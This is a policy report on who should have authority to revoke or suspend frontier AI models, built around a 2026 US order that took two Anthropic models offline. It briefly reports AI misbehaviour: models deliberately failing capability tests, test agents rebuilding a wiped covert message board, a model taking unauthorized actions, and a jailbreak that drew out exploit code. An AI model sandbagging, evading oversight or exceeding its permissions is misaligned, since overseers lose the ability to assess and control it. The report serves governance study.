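# Who should hold the authority to revoke a frontier AI capability

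## What it means to revoke an AI capability

Revoking an AI capability means ending or restricting access to an AI model, or to one of its abilities, after its release. For example, the AI company Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer on June 12, 2026, after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This report concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Holding back an unreleased model is not revocation, because hospitals, businesses and other companies' software can come to depend on a model only after its release.

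A person or body holds the power to revoke an AI capability if their decision is enough to revoke it, or if revocation requires their consent. Legislators have so far said little about who should hold this power. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez found that only seven of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and that none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

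### Degrees of revocation

A developer can revoke an AI capability without shutting the whole model down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on incident response in cybersecurity and sorts a developer's options into five categories: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often users may query the model, restrictions on a capability or feature, restrictions on what customers may use the model for, and shutdown. Within that range, four actions matter most to the question of who should decide: blocking a user, filtering one ability, suspending the model and deleting its weights.

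Blocking a user is the mildest way to revoke a capability. The developer puts an account or a group on a blocklist, and everyone else keeps access. An allowlist restricts the model to named users, such as outside auditors or emergency services.

A developer can filter one ability by setting an automated classifier to check for a dangerous subject. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the June episode, with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company began with a very broad biology filter, so that it could offer the model while research continued, and later rewrote the filter's rules to allow harmless uses. The model still has the ability behind the filter, so the revocation lasts only until someone finds a way around it. O'Brien and colleagues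 make a similar point about retraining a model with human feedback, which steers it away from dangerous answers without directly removing the capability.

Suspension takes the model away from everyone while the developer keeps it in storage. Deletion destroys the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A developer can end a suspension by turning the service back on, but if no copy of the weights survives, it can undo a deletion only by training the model again. Deletion may also destroy evidence of what went wrong. Perez notes that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress since July 2026, would require developers to preserve a model's weights and operating data whenever the government ordered a stop. Deletion is therefore a poor emergency measure, and if it is appropriate at all, it is only after an investigation.

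A company can restrict a capability instead of removing it only if it can enforce the restriction. O'Brien and colleagues describe two invented cases. In one, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and customers use the extra capacity to build swarms of automated agents, some of which turn up in a campaign to destabilize a small country. The company restores the old limit but exempts emergency services and energy firms. In the other, attackers use a rival's leaked model to break through a company's filters. The company considers keeping access open for vetted customers but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts too, which leaves full removal as the only option.

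In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the published procedures of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found partial versions of a graduated set of measures: slowing a customer's access, suspending the customer, retiring a model version and closing the whole platform. Ansari judges that these measures could be deployed today if the company running the model cooperates.

### Five questions inside the "kill switch"

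Revoking an AI capability raises five questions: who may decide to revoke it, who can carry out the decision, what evidence justifies it, who reviews it, and who may return the model to service. The phrase "kill switch" merges these questions because it suggests a single device with an obvious owner. Perez makes a similar division and treats a stop as an institutional practice for which the technical device is only a precondition.

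Revoking an AI capability takes both authority, the right to decide on the revocation, and capacity, the technical means to carry it out. Different people or institutions often hold the two. In June the Commerce Department claimed the authority, but only Anthropic could cut off the users. Conversely, an engineer with access to the servers can stop a model but may not be entitled to. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between technical and institutional control, and argues that technical control gives little protection unless someone has the information, authority, independence and time to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act covers both authority and capacity. It would require leading AI firms to build the capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems, and give the Department of Homeland Security the authority to order them to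 do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but doesn't specify who may order its use.

A decision to revoke an AI capability does not take effect immediately, even when one body controls both the decision and its execution. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) distinguish the legal act that ends an AI agent's authority from the moment the agent stops, and propose logging both times so that anyone can measure the gap. The gap has legal consequences because, under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorized may remain bound to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith and has not heard of the revocation.

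O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers set thresholds for evidence in advance. For example, proof that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen would trigger an emergency meeting and the restriction of access to a short list of safety-critical users. But many of the laws Perez surveyed leave the regulated firm to judge whether it has crossed a threshold. Models can also distort the evidence by deliberately failing tests of their own dangerous abilities, as experiments have shown.

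Vaccine trials show that the decision to stop can be separate from the review and the decision to restart. In the COVID-19 trials that O'Brien and colleagues describe, either the sponsoring company or an independent safety board could pause a trial on its own after a participant fell ill. The board then investigated and recommended whether to restart, and regulators could accept the recommendation or ask for more. AstraZeneca needed regulators in five countries to agree before it could continue one of its trials. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the June episode, access returned on July 1, the day after the government lifted its controls. Anthropic and the government had negotiated the terms privately, and in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado objects that they published no standard for what had satisfied the government.

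### Where a running agent can be halted

Capacity is harder to locate when the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks through other software. When a model "sends" an email, it only produces a request, and a separate program that holds the account password sends the message. The model and the program usually run on different firms' servers, and Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene.

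| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer (the business using the agent) | The program, which may retry, pick another tool or take another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The model, for all its other users; someone can also restart the program elsewhere |
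| The model's servers | Model provider | The program, with its requests to other services still pending |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in place, because export controls govern who acquires them and not how owners run them |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | Anything the agent has set going elsewhere; the cut may also corrupt the logs |

Revoking a model is different from halting one agent. The model provider can withdraw a model from the market by acting at the two sites it controls, which ends all new output. Halting a particular agent also requires someone to deal with the program and its pending requests, which are the deployer's responsibility. No single party controls all six sites. Perez found no law in force that covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, and none that provides for a halt at several sites at once.

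Halting an agent at any site also does not undo what it has already done, such as making a payment, sending a message or changing a record. The list of sites is incomplete. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents under test turned a shared store of software components into a message board, which Perez counts as another place to intervene. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI wiped the board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

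### Hosted models and published weights

Revoking a capability depends on someone still controlling the model. A hosted model runs on servers that belong to its developer or a cloud partner. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers, but the weights, as Rozenshtein points out, never leave the provider. The provider can revoke access by refusing to answer requests. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy, remove its safeguards through further training and pass it on, and the developer has no account to suspend. O'Brien and colleagues exclude these open-weight models from their framework because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable. A leak of a hosted model's weights has the same effect as publication.

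A developer, an agency or a court may keep the authority to revoke a published model, and could perhaps compel companies within its reach to stop hosting it, but nobody can recall the copies. Dividing the authority among several key holders does not help, because the copies run without their keys. Maldonado concludes that the time to act on open weights is before publication. After that, control over the chips remains, which Ansari treats as the fallback. Ansari also rated how well twenty mechanisms for governing models in use would work against a state that runs a model on its own infrastructure, and found seventeen inadequate and the other three only partly effective. Blycha and colleagues propose that banks and other businesses refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but concede that this cannot prevent someone from copying an open-weight model onto outside hardware.

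Open weights also weaken the case for revoking hosted models. Maldonado would require the government to show, before restricting a hosted model, that the capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems, because users would otherwise move to models that no US authority can patch or switch off. This is a sound test of whether a revocation will achieve anything, but it carries less weight when the hosted model is well ahead of any published model or much easier to use for harm.

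### Two errors

A holder can fail by leaving a capability in use when it should have been stopped (failure to revoke) or by stopping one that should have stayed in use (wrongful revocation). Perez illustrates both with the red stop button beside an escalator.

On February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. McCluskey died ten days later. Everyone present could see the danger and had the authority and ability to act, which shows that giving a power to many people does not ensure that one of them uses it.

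The opposite error is pressing the button for no reason, as a prankster might. An escalator's emergency stop is abrupt and can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once left its buttons unpublicized for that reason, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Making the button easier to find helps people stop the escalator in an emergency, but it also makes needless stops more likely.

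Wrongly stopping an AI model does more harm as people come to rely on it. A shutdown can break customers' applications, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could cause deaths. When a single decision has catastrophic stakes, whoever holds the authority to stop a model should do so if in doubt, because a suspension, unlike a catastrophe, can be reversed. Over many decisions, it is less clear that the holder should always stop when in doubt. Companies may disclose less if every weakness they disclose leads to a recall, as Maldonado argues, and a holder who hears of fewer weaknesses will miss more of the serious ones.

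### The candidate holders and three tests

There are five main candidates for the power:

- **The developer alone.** It runs the servers and knows the model best, though it lacks the full context in which customers use the model, a problem that *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) labels "authority without consequence".
- **A government agency, by order.** The agency decides and the developer carries out the decision.
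- **A government that holds the key itself.** Officials could stop a model without the developer's help, for instance through renewable authorization, under which chips cease to run unless someone periodically renews their permission.
- **Several parties who must agree.** In a threshold scheme, any *k* of *n* holders can act together and fewer than *k* cannot. They may keep their keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key only when the required people authorize it, or place them in escrow with a third party who may use them only under stated conditions.
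- **A court.** A judge could order a revocation on the evidence, or supply ratification, which is a second body's approval, within a fixed time, of an emergency act already taken.

These candidates differ in speed, risk of capture and legitimacy. Speed is the time from the first sign of danger to when the capability is actually out of use, and it must be short enough for the stop to change the outcome. A holder is captured when it comes to serve a private, commercial or political interest instead of the purpose for which it received the power. A holder is legitimate if the people who bear the consequences, including those who lose a tool they rely on, have good reason to accept that it was entitled to decide.

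## The developer decides alone

In the United States, the developer of a hosted model has the power to revoke it by default. Perez finds that Congress has enacted no rules for stopping AI systems, and that state AI laws make companies report, assess or disclose risks without giving anyone the power to halt a model. The case for leaving the decision with the developer rests on four premises:

- The developer knows the model best, because it trained and tested it.
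- The developer controls the servers, so its decision takes effect without anyone else's help.
- The developer can act within minutes, while an agency or a court must first gather evidence.
- The developer can choose the narrowest remedy, such as filtering one ability, where an outsider may only know how to order a shutdown.

If all four hold, giving the decision to anyone else makes it slower, blunter or less well informed.

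*Final Authority in AI Governance* calls this position "frontier-provider sovereignty" and sets out its merits before arguing against it. Developers often know more than their customers about how to test a model, how its abilities grow with scale and which results are early signs of catastrophic risk. They may therefore spot a dangerous ability that customers cannot detect in time, and respond before it spreads.

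Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has not asked for developers to have the last word, although the paper treats him as the position's clearest advocate. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wants binding regulation under which unsafe releases would be "blocked or reversed". OpenAI argued the same month that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Neither company defends sole authority as a permanent arrangement, and they have it because nobody else has the authority to revoke a capability.

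The June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives the premises some support. Anthropic had 90 minutes to carry out the government's order, according to a news report that Perez cites. Anthropic also built the narrower remedy that ended the episode, a classifier that blocked the demonstrated way around the model's safeguards. But it had to cut off everyone at first because it could not sort users by nationality, so a developer can choose a narrow remedy only if it has already built the tools to carry it out.

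The paper's objection, "authority without consequence", is that the developer may judge a model's dangers well but misjudge what a particular customer should do, because it does not know the customer's contracts, local regulations, internal approvals or potential losses. The paper would therefore let developers limit what models can do, but leave the final say over a consequential action to the organization that takes it and answers for it. It compares public frameworks from the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada and finds that none gives developers final authority over what a business does with a model, though the EU comes closest.

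That division works less well for revocation. A hospital can refuse an action that its AI system proposes, but it cannot keep using a model that the developer has switched off. It suffers the consequences of a decision it had no part in. Developers therefore have good reason to warn customers and to keep essential users connected where they safely can. The case for giving customers a veto over an emergency stop is weaker, because a hospital cannot see what the model's other users are doing with it.

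### What the companies have promised

The leading developers publish policies on catastrophic risk: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each describes dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards the company intends to have in place when a model reaches them. The companies wrote these policies mainly for decisions about developing and releasing models, and included little about withdrawing a model that customers already use.

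Anthropic's promises have also become more conditional. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the first version of its policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it recommended for the whole industry.

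Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those past its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but has not yet matched their safeguards. Outside these situations, the company would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic (2026) explains in its changelog that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

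The policy covers models already in use. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that covers all its publicly deployed models and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. But the policy does not specify a level of risk at which Anthropic must withdraw a running model, a procedure for warning customers of a withdrawal, or conditions for returning a model to service.

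The other companies' policies are even vaguer about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Companies earned credit for making commitments, whether or not they kept them. A low score therefore means that outsiders have little basis for predicting what a company would do, but it does not prove that the company would act badly.

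This vagueness has legal consequences. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that has promised only to consider a pause would hardly break that promise by deciding not to pause.

### Who inside the company can stop a model

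Anthropic gives the most detailed account of its internal authority. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, implements and interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy and approves decisions about developing and deploying models. Anthropic also set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the board, to help hold the company to its public mission.

| Decision under Anthropic's policy | Who makes it |
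|---|---|
| Whether a risk assessment is adequate, and what to develop or deploy as a result | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Whether to go ahead when the case depends largely on rivals posing similar risks | Board and Trust must also approve |
| Whether to order an outside review of a risk report | The Trust can require one |
| Whether to change the policy | Board, in consultation with the Trust, on a proposal from the two executives |
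| Whether to withdraw a model already in use | No specific provision |

In ordinary cases, two executives decide and inform the board and the Trust afterward. The Trust can demand scrutiny, but this policy gives it no power to order a stop. At least 200 employees see each unredacted risk report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, but they cannot halt anything themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a more generous arrangement at Toyota, where any worker may pull a cord to stop the production line and may not be punished for it.

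The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left final decisions to the company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group, and allowed the board to reverse them. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sent such decisions to internal governance councils. Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, only Anthropic documented an executive risk officer in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 mentioned a similar role without describing it.

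A company may have this authority on paper and never use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an unused, untested power to stop is "a claim, not a fact". Developers have at least used the power on unreleased models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after two incidents in July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions, and that it was the second of the leading labs to disclose such a pause.

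Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees moved to safety work and that Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

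These decisions show that a developer will sometimes accept a delay for safety. They are weaker evidence that it would withdraw a product, because customers had not built anything on the delayed models and Anthropic could keep selling the ones it had already released.

### Judging one's own trigger

A developer that decides alone also judges whether the evidence calls for a decision. Applying Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for example, takes considerable judgment. The company considers the threshold met if AI could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly part of the reason.

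In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the equivalent threshold in its earlier policy, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In July it revised the definition so that steady AI progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. On November 2, Anthropic warned in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might soon meet the threshold. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, highlighted the company's admission in the same filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it had happened.

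Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. An assessment dated the day before had found that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the company's research as a whole.

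Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring a threshold met when it could have kept calling it uncertain. But the episode weakens the premise that the developer knows best, because a developer can know more than anyone else and still notice too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers likewise saw unauthorized traffic in May, two months before an audit revealed its significance in the incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Meeting the research threshold also does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Under version 3.4, a risk report that covers a model past the threshold needs outside review if Anthropic has redacted it heavily, but a mandatory delay still depends on what competitors are doing.

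The developer has a financial reason to read uncertain evidence favorably. It loses revenue as soon as it switches off a popular model, while much of the harm from leaving the model on falls on other people. A developer with large spending commitments also needs its models to keep earning. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years.

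Some financial pressure favors withdrawal. A developer whose model contributes to a catastrophe could lose far more than the revenue from a few weeks of service. Nolan (2026) also reports, in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November delay. That rise does not show how investors would react to a withdrawal, however, because they may tolerate caution about the next model more readily than the loss of a current one.

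Developers also fear that their rivals will carry on. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one company paused while others pressed ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against a long halt to development by one company, but a much weaker one against suspending a running model for a few days or filtering one of its abilities, because the company can continue its research in the meantime. A general appeal to competition also does not show whether customers could get the same dangerous ability elsewhere, which depends on the capability in question.

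Several companies also measure their own risk against their competitors'. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Anthropic requires its board and the Trust to approve any decision that rests largely on such a comparison. This is a sensible check, although both bodies are part of the company's own governance.

Developers mainly reply that responsible conduct spreads. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, and would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic has meanwhile opened itself to more scrutiny,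 for instance by giving the nonprofit evaluator METR access like an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

These replies are evidence about how one company behaves under its present leadership. They do not remove the conflict of interest, and the developers do not really claim that they do. Anthropic concludes in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. The developer still has a strong claim to act first in an emergency, when minutes matter, but only a weak claim to sole authority.

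### Customers who depend on the model

The argument from conflict of interest assumes that a developer will stop its models too rarely. Customers who depend on a model have the opposite worry, that a private company could cut them off or restrict their use for its own reasons. In 2026 the US military acted on that worry in a dispute with Anthropic.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It relaxed its usual terms for national-security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed the department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Amodei three days to accept such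 a clause. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The next day President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered military contractors and their partners to end all commercial activity with the company. Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to transfer its services to another provider and declared that the military would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). On March 3, he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. The government normally reserves that authority for foreign adversaries (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*, 2026).

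Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. The courts reached opposite results:

- In San Francisco, a federal judge temporarily blocked one designation in March as "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", while leaving the Pentagon free to use other suppliers, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that designation unlawful.
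- In Washington, a federal appeals court declined in April to suspend the other designation, although it thought Anthropic likely to suffer some irreparable harm, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing.

The Pentagon did not change course between Lin's ruling and the September decision. A week after the ruling, a senior official announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The September decision supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and was considering further review,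 according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

In their best argument, the government's lawyers told the San Francisco court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A buyer in that position must trust the developer not to weaken or alter the system later. The appeals court's majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the law.

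Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Pentagon's authority, and its lawyer warned that the measures would chill public debate. Judge Lin agreed that the government was punishing a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes Lin's observation that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products.

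The dispute conflated two powers that a developer has over a customer. It began over the first, the power to set terms of use in advance. A customer who dislikes the terms can refuse them and buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon was always free to do. The second is the power to disable or change a system after the customer has come to rely on it. Buying elsewhere does little to solve this problem, because any developer that controls its model has the same power. The government's concern about dependence is therefore reasonable, even if its treatment of Anthropic was retaliation.

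A national-security memorandum from the Trump administration says that no company may switch off, weaken or substantially change an AI system on which the military depends "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", as quoted in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* by Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer. The developer of such a system may keep the capacity to revoke it but loses the authority to do so alone.

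The rule protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation, but it reduces the developer's main advantage, which is speed. A developer that found a serious flaw in a military model might need permission before switching off the affected ability. Officials could reduce the delay by approving certain emergency measures in advance, so the developer could apply them at once and report afterward.

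Krikorian also notes that the memorandum does not cover civilian users, and argues that the government's June order did to them what the memorandum forbids companies to do to the military, when a single decision, made in one evening on verbal evidence, disabled a system that millions relied on. The same rule of prior consent would not work for civilian users. The military can answer a request for approval through one chain of command, but a public model's users have no one who can answer for them all, and one of them may be the person misusing it.

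## A government agency gives the order

Under this arrangement, a government agency has the authority to revoke a capability, and the developer keeps the ability to carry out the order. A public model could harm many people who do not use it, and an elected government can claim to act for them as well as for users.

The case for giving a government agency this authority starts with the fact that the public bears much of the risk. If someone uses a model to attack a bank or build a pathogen, most of the victims will have no contract with the developer and no shares in it, so they have no private means of influencing its decisions. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that the referee must be separate from the players, as in any sport. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen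 and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. That level of concern makes it harder to treat the matter as a company's private business, though the poll does not show that Americans want an agency to hold this power.

An agency can also bind every firm at once. Developers fear that if they withdraw a model their rivals will carry on, but they have much less reason to fear this if the order covers their rivals too. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market", and a careful company can do nothing about that model if another firm owns it.

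Finally, an agency can act on secret intelligence. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was giving selected organizations early access to Mythos, its strongest model for finding software flaws. It gave the US government a list of 111 recipients and later added about 50, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Officials suspected one recipient, a telecommunications company, of ties to China and asked Anthropic to cut it off, which Anthropic quickly did. A developer that checks its own customers could easily miss such ties. But outsiders cannot check the government's suspicion, and the company named in news reports has denied any link.

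### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before the White House stopped two AI models. The order relied on voluntary review of frontier models before release, and the White House declined to create a power to stop them. Perez points out that the order does not specify who may halt a model in use. Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. The only firm enforcement provision, section 4, directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Officials who wanted to stop a model therefore had to find their authority in another law.

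On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to vetted partners for defensive work. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. At the launch, Anthropic told customers it expected people to find narrower jailbreaks.

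Within two days, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also supplies it with computing power. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

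On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", which it did not describe. The government stated no legal basis for the demand, and Anthropic did not meet the deadline. The written order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic disagreed with both the demand and the order, but it obeyed the order and had both models offline by about 10 p.m.

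The letter required a license before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", as quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The rule therefore covered a French customer in Paris, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's French engineers. The letter did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so the company cut off everyone, including Americans.

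The government intended that result. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Commerce used a rule about foreigners to get a general shutdown that no statute clearly authorized it to order.

### What the two sides said

The government and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of almost everything that led to the order. The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, a White House adviser, and from unnamed officials, some of whom spoke to Axios for *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic's account comes from its public statements and from people close to the company.

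| Point in dispute | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The release of Fable 5 | Anthropic failed to honor the June 2 executive order | The government had explicitly approved it |
| What the jailbreak unlocked | Enough for the "operability of a cyber weapon" | A few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models also find |
| Anthropic's response | It refused to fix the problem or pull the model | It did not refuse |
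| The evidence | The government ran its own tests | Officials gave only a verbal account of one narrow jailbreak |

The public evidence about the jailbreak favors Anthropic. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon experiment on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's reaction "seems way out of line" with its contents. Neither source is fully independent, because Anthropic ran the tests and gave Moussouris the report, but the government has published no findings to compare with theirs.

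A defender of the order could reply that the particular vulnerabilities matter less than the failure of the safeguards, because a technique that extracts a harmless answer might also extract a dangerous one. That is a reasonable argument for a short pause to test how far the technique goes, but a weaker one for keeping Fable 5 offline for nineteen days. It hardly applies to Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had access to most of what Fable's safeguards withheld.

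### The staged return

By June 14, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem. The official said that both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, found its changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

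The government let a group of US organizations, about 100 according to Maldonado, use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that was their view of the old safeguards too, the long shutdown is hard to explain on technical grounds.

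Stopping the models was far easier than bringing them back. A single letter from Lutnick, sent at the president's direction, took them offline. Several agency heads had to approve their return, after talks that also involved the national cyber director, the White House science office and the Treasury. No rule specified whose approval Anthropic needed, so the company could not know in advance when it had done enough.

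### The legal basis

Rozenshtein considers the legal framework for the order plausible on its face, and distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control:

- **The weights** are the clearest case of controlled technology. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign employees and not its ordinary users.
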